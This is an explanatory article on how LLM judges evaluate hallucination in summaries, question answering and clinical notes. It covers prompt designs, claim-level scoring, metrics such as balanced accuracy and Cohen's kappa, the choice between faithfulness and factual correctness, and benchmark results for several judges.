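# Using LLM judges to evaluate hallucination: how reliable they are and how human-annotated examples improve them

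## What an LLM judge of hallucination does and how it is scored

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often write text that should be based on a particular document, such as a summary of a news article or an answer drawn from pages found by a search (known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The document is the source and the generated text is the response. A hallucination is anything in the response that the source contradicts or does not support. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the source, the response and instructions, and returns a verdict on whether the response contains a hallucination.

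An invented example illustrates the main terms. Suppose the source is this notice: "Millbrook library closed in March so that builders could repair the roof. It will reopen on 4 June." A model summarises it as: "Millbrook library shut in March for roof repairs. It reopens on 4 July. The repairs cost £200,000." The first sentence is supported because it paraphrases the notice. The second is contradicted because the notice gives a different date. The third is unsupported because the notice doesn't mention the cost. A response can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, as the third sentence would be if the repairs did cost £200,000.

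People can find such claims by reading both texts, but this is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4, so the 6,500 they wanted to evaluate would have cost $26,000. One reader per text is often not enough. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) notes that datasets of this kind usually collect three judgments per summary, and that some work puts the number needed for high agreement at eight. Each new model's output also has to be annotated, which is impractical by hand for a public leaderboard of hallucination rates like the one run by the software company Vectara. It covers more than 130 LLMs, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025).

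Older automatic metrics take little compute, but they mostly count the words that two texts share, so an error such as writing July instead of June barely changes the score.

### From entailment models to LLM judges

The first serious attempts used a task called textual entailment, which *TRUE* (2022) traces to work from 2006. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes closely match the three cases in the library summary. According to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), Falke and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

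Off-the-shelf entailment models at first scored 52% when used to check summaries against articles, where guessing gets 50%. Laban and colleagues found that much of the problem was input length, because the models had learned from single sentences and were now reading whole articles. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although the article did not support the summary's last sentence. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the highest probability that any article sentence entailed that last sentence was 0.04.

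Fine-tuned detectors, usually small models trained only for this job, came next. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues made training data by applying rules to sentences from source documents, for example negating them, and trained a model to detect which sentences were no longer consistent with the source. Later detectors were trained on errors that GPT-4 was prompted to write, or on human labels. Vectara's detector, HHEM, is also a fine-tuned model, and its open version has only 110 million parameters.

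LLM judges date from early 2023. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT a short instruction and no training, and it beat the previous best methods on six of nine datasets. Older kinds of detector are still in use, and new ones keep appearing. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five "decision models", which are cheaper than generative LLMs, with the LLM gpt-6-sol on 9,852 samples. It recommends the decision models for some types of hallucination, after validation.

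### What goes into the prompt and what comes back

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where P is the language model, x is the material being evaluated, C is the context (mainly the prompt template), and ⊕ is the designer's chosen way of combining x and C. The resulting evaluation, E, can be a score, a yes or no, a preference between two texts, or a choice from a list. For hallucination, it is usually a yes or no about the whole response or a piece of it.

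A prompt for the library summary might read as follows (the wording is invented):

> Decide whether the summary contains anything the article does not support. Use only the article, not outside knowledge. Article: [the notice]. Summary: [the three sentences]. Explain your reasoning briefly, then answer "faithful" or "hallucinated".

A good judge would reply that the notice gives 4 June and mentions no cost, and would end with "hallucinated". Luo and colleagues' prompt has the same parts: an instruction, a one-sentence definition of consistency, the article, the summary, and a slot for yes or no. Their second version also asked the model to reason step by step before answering, but the model sometimes gave its verdict first. Because a language model generates text in order, reasons written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. The model also gave answers that fit neither label, such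 as "mostly consistent", and the researchers counted these as inconsistent.

LLM judges differ in how much output they are asked to produce. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes a minimal protocol in which the judge reads the context, the question and the answer, then outputs a single token, True for hallucinated or False for supported. The probability of True is the score, and the researchers set the cut-off on separate labelled data. The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) asks GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a written reason and the exact words in the summary that lack support. A person can check that kind of verdict in seconds, which is hard to do when the judge outputs only True.

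All of these prompts can be zero-shot, with instructions alone, or few-shot, with some correctly labeled examples as well. *FlashAttention with Statistics* tests templates with no examples and with eight. The boundary is a little blurry. One prompt by Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, includes a toy case in which bananas are yellow in the source and green in the response. Tamber and colleagues reasonably still class that prompt as zero-shot, because the toy case shows the output format but doesn't show how to judge difficult cases.

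Real examples do not automatically help. Luo and colleagues tried few-shot prompts in 2023 but dropped them because performance varied with the labels, order and number of the examples. Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method whose examples are other models' responses to the same source, annotated by people.

### One verdict for the response, or one for each claim

With most of the prompts above, the judge gives one verdict on the whole response. A judge can instead split the response into claims and judge each one separately. Min and colleagues argued for splitting because a single verdict loses information. In their example, one response has two thirds of its facts right and another has a tenth, but an all-or-nothing rule gives both zero. Sentences are also too coarse a unit, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

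Their procedure has two steps, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. First, a model rewrites the response as a list of short statements, each containing one piece of information. Then a model checks each statement against the source. The score is the fraction of statements that are supported. *HalluScan* (2026) subtracts this fraction from one to get a hallucination score.

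The library summary's score depends on how the summary is split into claims. Splitting it by sentence gives one supported claim out of three. Splitting it into atomic facts divides the first sentence into two (the library shut in March; the reason was the roof), which gives two supported facts out of four. Min and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. The second assumption seems the least realistic to apply widely, since a wrong dose in a medical summary and a wrong middle initial would count the same.

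Some evaluations want a pass or fail instead of a fraction, so they need a rule for combining the results for each claim. Jacovi and colleagues fail the whole response if a single claim that needs support lacks it, and their successor benchmark, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps that rule. It is simple and strict, but long responses are more likely to fail. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each. If each fact independently had a 98% chance of being supported, roughly half of such biographies would fail.

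Sentence-by-sentence prompts fall between the two procedures. In one that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for instance), gives a rationale, and quotes the source passage that supports or contradicts the sentence, if there is one. This takes a single call to the model, whereas full claim-by-claim judging needs a separate step to split the text into claims, which can introduce errors.

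### Scoring the judge against human labels

Researchers test a judge by running it on responses that people have already labelled and comparing its verdicts with their labels. This gives four counts: hallucinated responses the judge flags (true positives, TP), hallucinated responses it passes (false negatives, FN), faithful responses it passes (true negatives, TN), and faithful responses it flags (false positives, FP). The usual measures are all calculated from these counts.

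- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the human label.
- Sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN), the share of hallucinated responses that the judge flags. Many papers call it recall.
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of faithful responses that the judge passes.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.
- F1 for the hallucinated class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right. Macro F1 is the average of this number and the same number worked out for the faithful class.
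- Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two labellers would reach if each kept their own rate of flagging but flagged at random.

In an invented set of 100 summaries, 10 are hallucinated. A judge that passes every summary has an accuracy of 90%. Its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A useful judge that catches 8 of the 10 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 faithful ones has a lower accuracy, 89%. The last column below shows the useful judge with the same sensitivity and specificity on a set in which half of the summaries are hallucinated.

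| Measure (invented figures) | Passes everything, 10 of 100 hallucinated | Useful judge, 10 of 100 hallucinated | Useful judge, 50 of 100 hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Judges like the one in the first column exist. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports a detector for mental-health chatbots that passed every response and scored between 86% and 90% accuracy. A subtler case comes from Jacovi and colleagues, who compared seven prompts on 402 human-labelled responses, about 87% of them faithful. GPT-4o, asked for a single verdict on each response, reached 84.7% accuracy, no better than passing everything would have earned, and it let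 through 93.6% of the unfaithful responses. With a strict sentence-by-sentence prompt its accuracy fell to 80.5%, but it now caught 68% of the unfaithful responses. Balanced accuracy, worked out from their error rates, rises from 53% to 75%. (Their "positive" class is the faithful one, so their "false positive rate" is the share of hallucinated responses that slip through. Papers differ on this, and it is worth checking before comparing numbers.)

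Jacovi and colleagues chose their prompts by macro F1, which avoids the worst of this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* also uses macro F1, and there the choice of metric changed which model ranked first. On 320 labelled responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 81%, but a macro F1 of 57, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best macro F1, 65, with an accuracy of 76%.

Macro F1 still changes with the proportion of faithful examples in the test set, as the last two columns of the table show, and so does kappa. The six datasets that Laban and colleagues gathered range from 6% to 91% faithful summaries, which is why they chose balanced accuracy. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason to use it when a judge compares models. The hallucination rate that a judge reports is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). The useful judge above would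 report 17% for a model that hallucinates 10% of the time and 24% for one that hallucinates 20% of the time. The true gap of ten points shrinks to seven because it is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.7. Balanced accuracy is this factor on a different scale, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of any real difference between models.

In a simulation by Collot and colleagues, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulated judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many judges were very poor, and the margins may well differ for real ones. Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which won't suit every user. In one of their real cases, the judge with the higher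 balanced accuracy caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the other caught 47 and raised 69. Someone who has to review every flag by hand could reasonably prefer the second judge.

Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance, and researchers use it between human annotators as well as between a judge and a human. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) reports two cases with the same raw agreement but very different kappas, using short texts generated from structured facts. One LLM judge matched the manual labels on 97 of 110 outputs from an older, fine-tuned model, and on 97 of 110 from a newer, prompted one. Kappa was 0.56 for the older model and 0.07 for the newer one. The judge had found 11 of 14 faithfulness failures in the older model's texts and 1 of 9 in the newer model's. Collot and colleagues object that correcting for chance is pointless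 when the true label is known. For hallucination, however, the "true" label is some person's reading of two texts, and other people may read them differently, so kappa is still useful.

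## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Suppose a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true. An LLM judge has to apply one of these standards, and if the people who labelled the test data applied the other, the judge will score badly even if it reads the text well.

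The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time, as Liu and colleagues describe. In machine translation, it first meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the source document didn't support, true or not. When people began asking models questions without attaching a document, it came to cover false statements in general.

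A measure's name can also be misleading. *HalluScan* reports a "faithfulness" score, but its judge checks claims against general knowledge as well as the supplied text. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, a "faithfulness hallucination" is an answer based on a misreading of the question.

Liu and colleagues ask anyone who builds an evaluation to state what counts as the truth, how much of it was available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. This is a sensible minimum, and many evaluations leave at least one of these unstated.

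### Two criteria and four cases

The clearest statement of the main choice comes from Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They study datasets that pair each question with a short reference answer and no document. For an answer a and a reference R, they define two functions that return 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

- y_faith(a, R) = **1**[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c]
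- y_fact(a, R) = **1**[∃c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c ∨ (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c))]

R ⊨ c means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim c, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. The first function (faithfulness) flags an answer if at least one of its claims lacks enough evidence in the reference. The second (factual correctness) flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a false specific, checkable detail, such as a name or a date.

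One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The answers below are invented, though the last is close to one a model gave.

| Answer | Case | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne. | Right answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales. | Right answer, false addition | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney. | Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
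| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria. | Right answer, true addition | 1 | 0 |

The criteria disagree only in the last row. If the reference is true, the first function, which checks faithfulness, flags everything the second one flags. Any extra flags it raises are on true statements that aren't in the reference or on remarks too vague to check.

Hallucinations are harder to define when the source is wrong. Suppose the library notice from the previous section had misprinted the reopening date. A summary that copied the misprint would be faithful but false, so only the second function would flag it. If a summary silently corrected the date, both functions would flag it for contradicting the source, even though it was true. The reply about Sherlock Holmes has the same problem. Choosing between the two functions doesn't settle such conflicts, so an evaluation needs a separate rule for them.

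### The same judges under both criteria

The distinction matters because researchers often test hallucination detectors on answers that software has labelled. Valjakka and colleagues review several detector papers that count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passes a threshold. This method penalises added information whether or not it is true.

To measure the effect, they drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts combined) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, which gave 900 question–answer pairs. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness and looked things up when the reference wasn't enough to judge a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the pairs and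 agreed with the first on 271, which gives a kappa of 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879).

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and barred the use of outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt distinguished claims that are missing from the reference from claims that contradict it, and included a short decision tree for the judge to follow. The table gives kappa against the first annotator for the two strongest models.

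| Answers written by | GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | GPT-5.4, factual prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.306 | 0.779 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.240 | 0.766 | 0.740 | 0.764 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 0.619 | 0.693 | 0.706 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all of Mistral-7B's hallucinated answers, but it also flagged 144 of the 147 correct ones, and its agreement with the annotator was barely better than chance. Under the factual prompt, it flagged 40 of the correct answers and missed 17 hallucinated ones.

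Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, and seems to have applied something close to factual correctness under both prompts. The faithfulness prompt told the judges to flag unsupported claims, which GPT-5.4 seems to have done, so Claude's consistency doesn't make it the better judge. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their data can't show which model followed that prompt better. For someone evaluating summaries, Claude's leniency could be a bigger problem than GPT-5.4's strictness.

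The gain clearly comes from the criterion, although the two prompts also differ in length and layout. To separate these effects, the researchers wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the factual one, and tested them with GPT-5-mini. Across all 900 answers, kappa was 0.409 (terse) and 0.305 (structured) for the faithfulness prompts, and 0.714 (terse) and 0.739 (structured) for the factual prompts. A decision tree added almost nothing to the factual prompt and reduced agreement under the faithfulness one, perhaps because the judge then applied the unwanted criterion more consistently.

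A second experiment tested whether true additions cause the false alarms. The researchers took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without rewording anything. People checked the results and threw out two, leaving 138. Average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers (73 of 138) and 23.2% of the shortened ones (32 of 138). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went the other way. Additions therefore account for more than half of these false alarms, but a fair number have some other cause.

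The study covers only English text, short references and answers from three small models. Its labels come mainly from one annotator, and nobody recorded how often that person had to look beyond the reference. Both follow-up experiments used only GPT-5-mini. Of the 900 answers, 258 hit a length limit and stopped mid-text, and agreement was lower on those. GPT-5.4's kappa under the factual prompt was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on cut-off ones. Almost any elaboration goes beyond references this short, so the gap between the criteria is probably smaller when the source is a whole document.

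### Medical notes

A long source doesn't remove the problem if the response is supposed to interpret it. Doctors increasingly use "ambient scribes", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A good note puts what the patient said into clinical terms. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe correctly turned an exchange about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations", a phrase that a judge would not find in the transcript.

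Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tried to measure how much this matters. They work for Augnito, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in the answer. They generated notes from 100 anonymised consultations and had an LLM judge check them with two prompts. The first told the judge to mark as hallucinated anything that nobody had directly stated. The second also accepted paraphrases, medical equivalents and "a medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw". The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the first prompt, 9.1% with the second, and 10.4% according to human annotators.

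Vachhani and colleagues sort claims into tiers, and their examples come from one patient with stomach pain:

- Direct statements, such as a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned. Both judges accepted these.
- Translations, such as "postprandial" for pain after eating, or lisinopril for the brand name Zestril. Only the second judge accepted these.
- Inferences, such as a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease that the doctor never named, drawn from the symptoms, months of ibuprofen and the tests ordered. Only the second judge accepted these.
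- Inventions and contradictions, such as a family history of colorectal cancer that nobody mentioned, or an allergy to the wrong drug. Both judges flagged these.

Much of what the literal judge flagged was clearly not hallucination, such as "lisinopril" when the patient said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug. But the match between 9.1% and 10.4% is limited evidence for the new criterion, because the study compares average rates, and a judge can reach the right average while flagging the wrong claims. The second judge could also consult entries from medical reference databases, so the study can't separate the effect of the new criterion from that of the extra information.

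Some of the accepted inferences are also debatable. The doctor never said "alert, in no acute distress", but the second judge accepted it as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs. The doctor also never mentioned considering referral to a specialist, but the judge accepted that plan because guidelines recommend it. The sample note also records a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, and the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years, so the number is invented, even though it reads like an ordinary translation into medical language.

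Commercial products make these kinds of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited three commercial scribes and found that two had documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. A doctor quoted in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of an outpatient trial, complained that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". Clinicians' own notes don't provide a clean standard either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In one case, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

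Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because studies define hallucination differently. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include inconsistencies and even omissions.

### Which additions to accept

Strict faithfulness is the right target when people want to know what a particular document says. Someone reading a summary of a contract usually can't tell which sentences came from the contract and which came from the model's memory, and even if one addition is true, the next may not be. Valjakka and colleagues accept this and criticize only benchmarks meant to measure factual correctness.

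A strict definition also depends less on the judge's knowledge. A judge that checks factual correctness has to determine whether "the capital of Victoria" is accurate. Without a search tool, it must rely on its training, and it may have learned the same error as the model it is judging.

The main argument against strictness is that it penalizes content readers want. If a reference answer is one word long, a strict judge rewards models for saying as little as possible. Vachhani and colleagues argue that in medicine, training models against a literal judge may produce notes that leave out necessary reasoning.

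Strict faithfulness is also hard to define, because understanding any text takes some background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. To a golf fan this is a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but a reader who didn't know that would find no support for it in the article.

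Their solution is a separate label, Out-Dependent, for sentences that follow from the document plus outside knowledge but not from the document alone. The FaithBench dataset's Benign and Questionable labels cover similar cases. Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, citing a reliable web page whenever they used the new label. About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. When Ding and colleagues gave these definitions to LLM judges, the judges mostly labelled the Out-Dependent sentences as faithful.

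How evaluators treat this group can greatly change a model's measured hallucination rate. Ding and colleagues found that 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were in the "not sure" classes, which consist mostly of Out-Dependent sentences. A strict evaluator who counted both would report a rate of about 22%.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the source is supposed to be complete. A trivia reference is not, since it gives only the answer and leaves out everything else that is true about Melbourne. A contract is complete when the task is to summarise it. Medical transcripts are in between, since the note should contain some of the doctor's reasoning but no events that didn't happen. Liu and colleagues would mark a claim "unknown" if nobody can evaluate it, and would not automatically count it as a hallucination. That seems right for trivia but too lenient for the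 library summary, because someone who asked what the notice said would not want an unexplained £200,000 in the answer.

Evaluators can avoid part of the choice by recording different kinds of error separately. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had a judge check each claim in a model's answers to medical exam questions against the supplied material and, if that didn't settle it, against passages from a collection of 346,691. They counted claims that the evidence contradicted separately from claims that it could neither support nor refute. In one test, three copies of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash answered as specialists and a moderator combined their answers. Compared with a single copy, contradicted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but uncheckable ones rose from 14.7% to 17.4%, so a single hallucination rate combining the two would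 have hidden the improvement.

Another option is to grade errors by how much they matter. The judge in *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, scores answers from 0 to 2. A plausible but unsupported side detail lowers the score by one point, and an unsupported claim in the core answer lowers it to 0. This matches how a clinician would see the errors, but the judge has to decide what counts as a side detail, and people may disagree about that too.

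### Writing the criterion into the prompt

The most important thing to put in the prompt is what the judge should do with a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For a summary, the wording could be (both of these are invented):

> The article is the only evidence. Flag any claim that the article contradicts or does not support, even if you know the claim is true. Accept paraphrases and anything that follows from the article alone.

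For a question with a short reference answer:

> The reference answer is correct but incomplete. Flag any claim that contradicts it, and any specific name, date, number or place that is false. Do not flag a true detail that the reference leaves out.

The second prompt can be short. The terse factual prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested did nearly as well as the full decision tree. Its key sentence was "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

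A few other cases need a decision in advance. Valjakka and colleagues count a mostly correct answer with a single wrong detail as a hallucination, whereas the *HalluScore* guidelines tell annotators to label a partly inaccurate answer "no hallucination" and mark the inaccurate words. Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I am not sure" as a hallucination, because it makes no false claim. The prompt should also specify whether the judge follows the source or well-known facts when they conflict.

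If the task allows inference, "reasonable inference" is too vague to be the only criterion. Vachhani and colleagues add a list of things the judge must always flag: a specific drug, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, a test or procedure that nobody mentioned, a diagnosis that neither the doctor's words nor the symptoms support, and anything that contradicts a stated fact. Because the consultations are by telephone, examination findings that nobody reported also belong on the list.

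It also helps to ask the judge for three labels (supported, contradicted, not in the source) instead of two. Evaluators can then decide whether to count claims that are not in the source as hallucinations without running the judge again, though finding out which of those claims are true takes a further check. Evaluators should report which labels they counted in the hallucination rate. For example, Jang and colleagues use these three labels to compare a model's reasoning with a patient's records, but report only the contradictions.

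A judge can pass a simple test of a criterion and still apply it badly, so its verdicts need checking against human labels made under the same criterion. All seven judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues passed a test of six simple cases, including one where the answer added true information. But when Llama-3-8B judged real answers with the same factual prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers from Mistral-7B.

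## How judges perform without examples, and where they go wrong

In 2025, Tamber and colleagues ran a range of zero-shot LLM judges and fine-tuned detectors on the same four sets of human-labelled summaries. The models are now old, so their results are best read as a baseline. The four sets are:

- AggreFact, which pools older datasets and standardises their labels. The part they used contains summaries from models that predate ChatGPT, such as T5 and BART.
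- *RAGTruth* (2024), which covers summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Its responses come from six LLMs, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. This comparison used only the summaries.
- TofuEval, whose summaries each cover one topic from a meeting. LLMs such as GPT-3.5 wrote them.
- *FaithBench*, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), with summaries by ten somewhat newer LLMs of passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed.

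The LLM judges used three prompts. The judge gives a verdict on the whole summary with two of them, the step-by-step prompt by Luo and colleagues and the prompt that Jacovi and colleagues had found best for GPT-4o. With the third, from the evaluation tool RAGAS, the judge verifies a list of claims that Llama-3.3 70B extracted beforehand. The table shows balanced accuracy for selected results.

| Judge or detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
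|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Luo prompt | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o, Jacovi prompt | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini-high, Jacovi prompt | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, Luo prompt | 79.2% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, Luo prompt | 60.8% | 63.7% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 58.2% |
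| Bespoke-MiniCheck 7B (fine-tuned), whole summary | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (fine-tuned), whole summary | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (fine-tuned), claim by claim | 73.2% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.1% |

GPT-4o with the Luo prompt had the best average score, 77.4%. No system scored above 68.8% on FaithBench. Fine-tuned detectors were competitive with all but the largest LLMs. Bespoke-MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, roughly matched a Llama model ten times its size.

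Larger models did better. With the Luo prompt, the average was 15 points higher for the 70B Llama than for the 8B, and about 10 points higher for Qwen-2.5 72B than for the 7B version.

The effect of the prompt depended on the model. GPT-4o's average changed by less than a point between the two whole-summary prompts, but Qwen-2.5 72B scored 75.3% with the Luo prompt and 67.4% with the Jacovi prompt. Llama-3.3 70B scored slightly higher with the Jacovi prompt. So a prompt tuned on one judge may not suit another.

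Splitting summaries into claims helped the weakest LLM and hurt the strongest. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 67.8% when it judged each claim separately and about 58% with either whole-summary prompt, while GPT-4o scored about four points lower with claims. Part of the small model's gain may come from the larger Llama that did the splitting, and the RAGAS prompt also differs in other ways. The fine-tuned detectors give a cleaner comparison because only the splitting changed. Splitting raised the average for four of the seven detectors and lowered it for three, but all seven improved on FaithBench, by 4 to 14 points.

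### Why FaithBench scores are so low

Twelve detectors tested on FaithBench scored between 44.9% and 57.7%. Bao and colleagues wanted the dataset to contain hard cases, so they kept passages for which a panel of five detectors had disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They warn that the results hold only for such challenging samples.

Testing detectors only on summaries they disagree about automatically lowers their scores, because it excludes the easy cases that all of them get right. If two detectors give different yes-or-no verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on a test made up entirely of such disagreements average 50%, even if each is right 99% of the time on other summaries. When five detectors disagree, between one and four are right, so their average accuracy on these cases can be anything from 20% to 80%.

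Some of the detectors used to select FaithBench's cases were then tested on them. These included HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with the Luo prompt, and Tamber and colleagues note that they may score lower on FaithBench as a result. For the LLM judges, this penalty seems small. With the Luo prompt, GPT-4o scored 22.6 points lower on FaithBench than on RAGTruth summaries. Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B, which were not used in the selection, dropped by 22.5 and 23.0 points, and o3-mini-high by 19.9. The selected cases are probably hard for LLM judges in general.

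Scores also depend on how borderline labels are counted. The original test counted Questionable summaries as hallucinated and Benign ones as faithful. Tamber and colleagues left both groups out, and GPT-4o scored 62.5% with nearly the same prompt, up from 56.3% in the original test. They also combined the annotators' labels differently, so the borderline cases may not explain the whole increase.

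On FaithBench, nearly all of the errors made by GPT-4o and o3-mini-high were misses. Tamber and colleagues' version has 396 summaries labelled Unwanted and 203 labelled consistent. These counts and the two published scores (balanced accuracy and macro F1) are enough to calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity. GPT-4o with the Luo prompt caught fewer than 30% of the Unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent ones. The best scorer, o3-mini-high with the Jacovi prompt, caught about 44% and wrongly flagged about 6%. The high rate of misses may explain why every fine-tuned detector improved on FaithBench when it judged claims separately, since a detector that rarely flags anything then has more chances to flag a summary.

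The near-50% scores are therefore a poor estimate of how well a judge performs on ordinary summaries, but they show that judges of that generation missed most of the subtle hallucinations.

### Newer judges

More recent models do better on older news summaries. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* tests GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of these summaries. On QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy was 86.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 87.7%. On SummEval, which has 1,600, they scored 88.7% and 86.9%, though a judge that passed every summary would have scored 81.6%.

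Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. Two of the researchers reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. With the revised labels, accuracy on QAGS-C rose to 90.2% for GPT-5 Mini and 96.2% for Gemini. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the reviewers saw the models' reasons before deciding and could have been swayed by them. On SummEval, both models reached about 91%, but the researchers reviewed only 100 of the 242 disputed cases and extrapolated to the rest.

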